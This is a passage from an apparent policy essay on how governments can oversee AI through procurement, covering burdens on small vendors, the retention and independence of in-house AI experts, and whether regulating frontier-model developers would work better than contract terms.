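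Most of the five layers can reduce this burden if governments design them with small vendors in mind. A pooled questionnaire lets a company answer once for hundreds of buyers. The agency can pay for its own tests, so the vendor only has to supply a working copy. Shared testing of models would help small vendors most, because many of them build on a model whose developer tells them little. If the central body published its results, a ten-person company could give the agency the same evidence about the underlying model as a large competitor. The refusal rules could still shut out a small vendor whose supplier won't promise notice of changes. That would be hard on the vendor, but claimants would face the same risk whatever its size.

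Experts may not stay, since AI companies can usually pay them more. Suppose that each expert stays for three years, takes six months to become useful, and leaves a post that takes six months to fill. The agency would get 30 productive months out of every 42, so a team of two would do the work of about 1.4 people. That is almost exactly what the 2,460 hours require, so the team would have no spare capacity.

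Pay may not be the main reason AI experts leave government. At the IRS, experts with substantial AI experience lost their jobs because they were still on probation. Some came back, while others had found work elsewhere. Officials there expected the gaps to be hard to fill because of how the dismissals happened and because staff now had to work in the office. Changing how it handles dismissals and office attendance would cost a government less than matching an AI company's salaries.

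Experts who stay can still lose their independence. An expert who hopes to work for Vendor A may go easy on it, and one whose manager likes the assistant may learn to write mild reports. Staff could disclose any job talks with a vendor and take no part in reviewing its bids. A long ban on joining AI companies would be safer in principle, but it would deter many of the people the agency wants to recruit. It might be better to have an expert from another agency repeat a few reviews each year without seeing the first expert's conclusions.

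Leaders can also remove the experts. When Hegseth shrank the Pentagon's weapons testing office, he ended its contractor support within seven days, and a work stoppage on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Agencies should therefore keep their own copies of test results. Legislators could also discourage such cuts by adapting ONR's licence conditions to bar an agency from starting a large AI purchase if it has lost its expert team and has not arranged cover.

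### Regulating vendors instead

The effort spent on improving procurement might be better spent on regulating the developers of frontier models. A law that bound developers would protect everyone, not only the buyer who signed a contract. A regulator could demand internal documents and unreleased test results and punish a company that lied, while a buyer can only ask for them and refuse to buy. An agency that pays 42 cents for 18 months of Grok also has little money to withhold. And a regulator needs only one team of experts, which is more realistic than a competent team in every agency and city.

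The main argument for overseeing AI through purchasing is practical. The Federation of American Scientists describes contract language as a politically viable tool that doesn't need new AI legislation. An agency can add a term to its next order, while a legislature may debate a bill for years and then pass one that doesn't suit a particular use, such as a benefits helpline. However, the federation's own figures weaken this argument, because so few state contracts include such terms.

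A government can also easily misuse its power as a buyer. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon tried to change what the company would allow and then punished it for refusing. An agency can bargain over terms in private and treat a favoured vendor more gently, whereas a law sets out duties in public, applies them to every company and gives each the same right to object.

The case for regulation is very strong for some harms. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the victims would probably have no contract with the developer, and a benefits agency would not make anyone safer by refusing to buy the model. A regulator with the right of entry could also check whether the developer's safety committee does its job, and act on its findings.

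But regulation can't replace an informed buyer. Britain regulates its nuclear operators closely, yet its regulator still requires them to keep enough expertise to judge their own contractors, because general rules can't cover every plant and job. Similarly, California's and the European Union's laws on frontier models concern developers' conduct and disclosures. Inspectors under either law are unlikely to test how Vendor A's assistant answers questions about appeal deadlines when given the benefits rulebook.

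The staffing example gives a rough idea of how the work would divide. If a regulator tested every frontier model and published the results, the benefits agency could skip the 5,000 hours of model checks. It would still need an employee of its own to do the 1,860 hours of work on the products it was buying.
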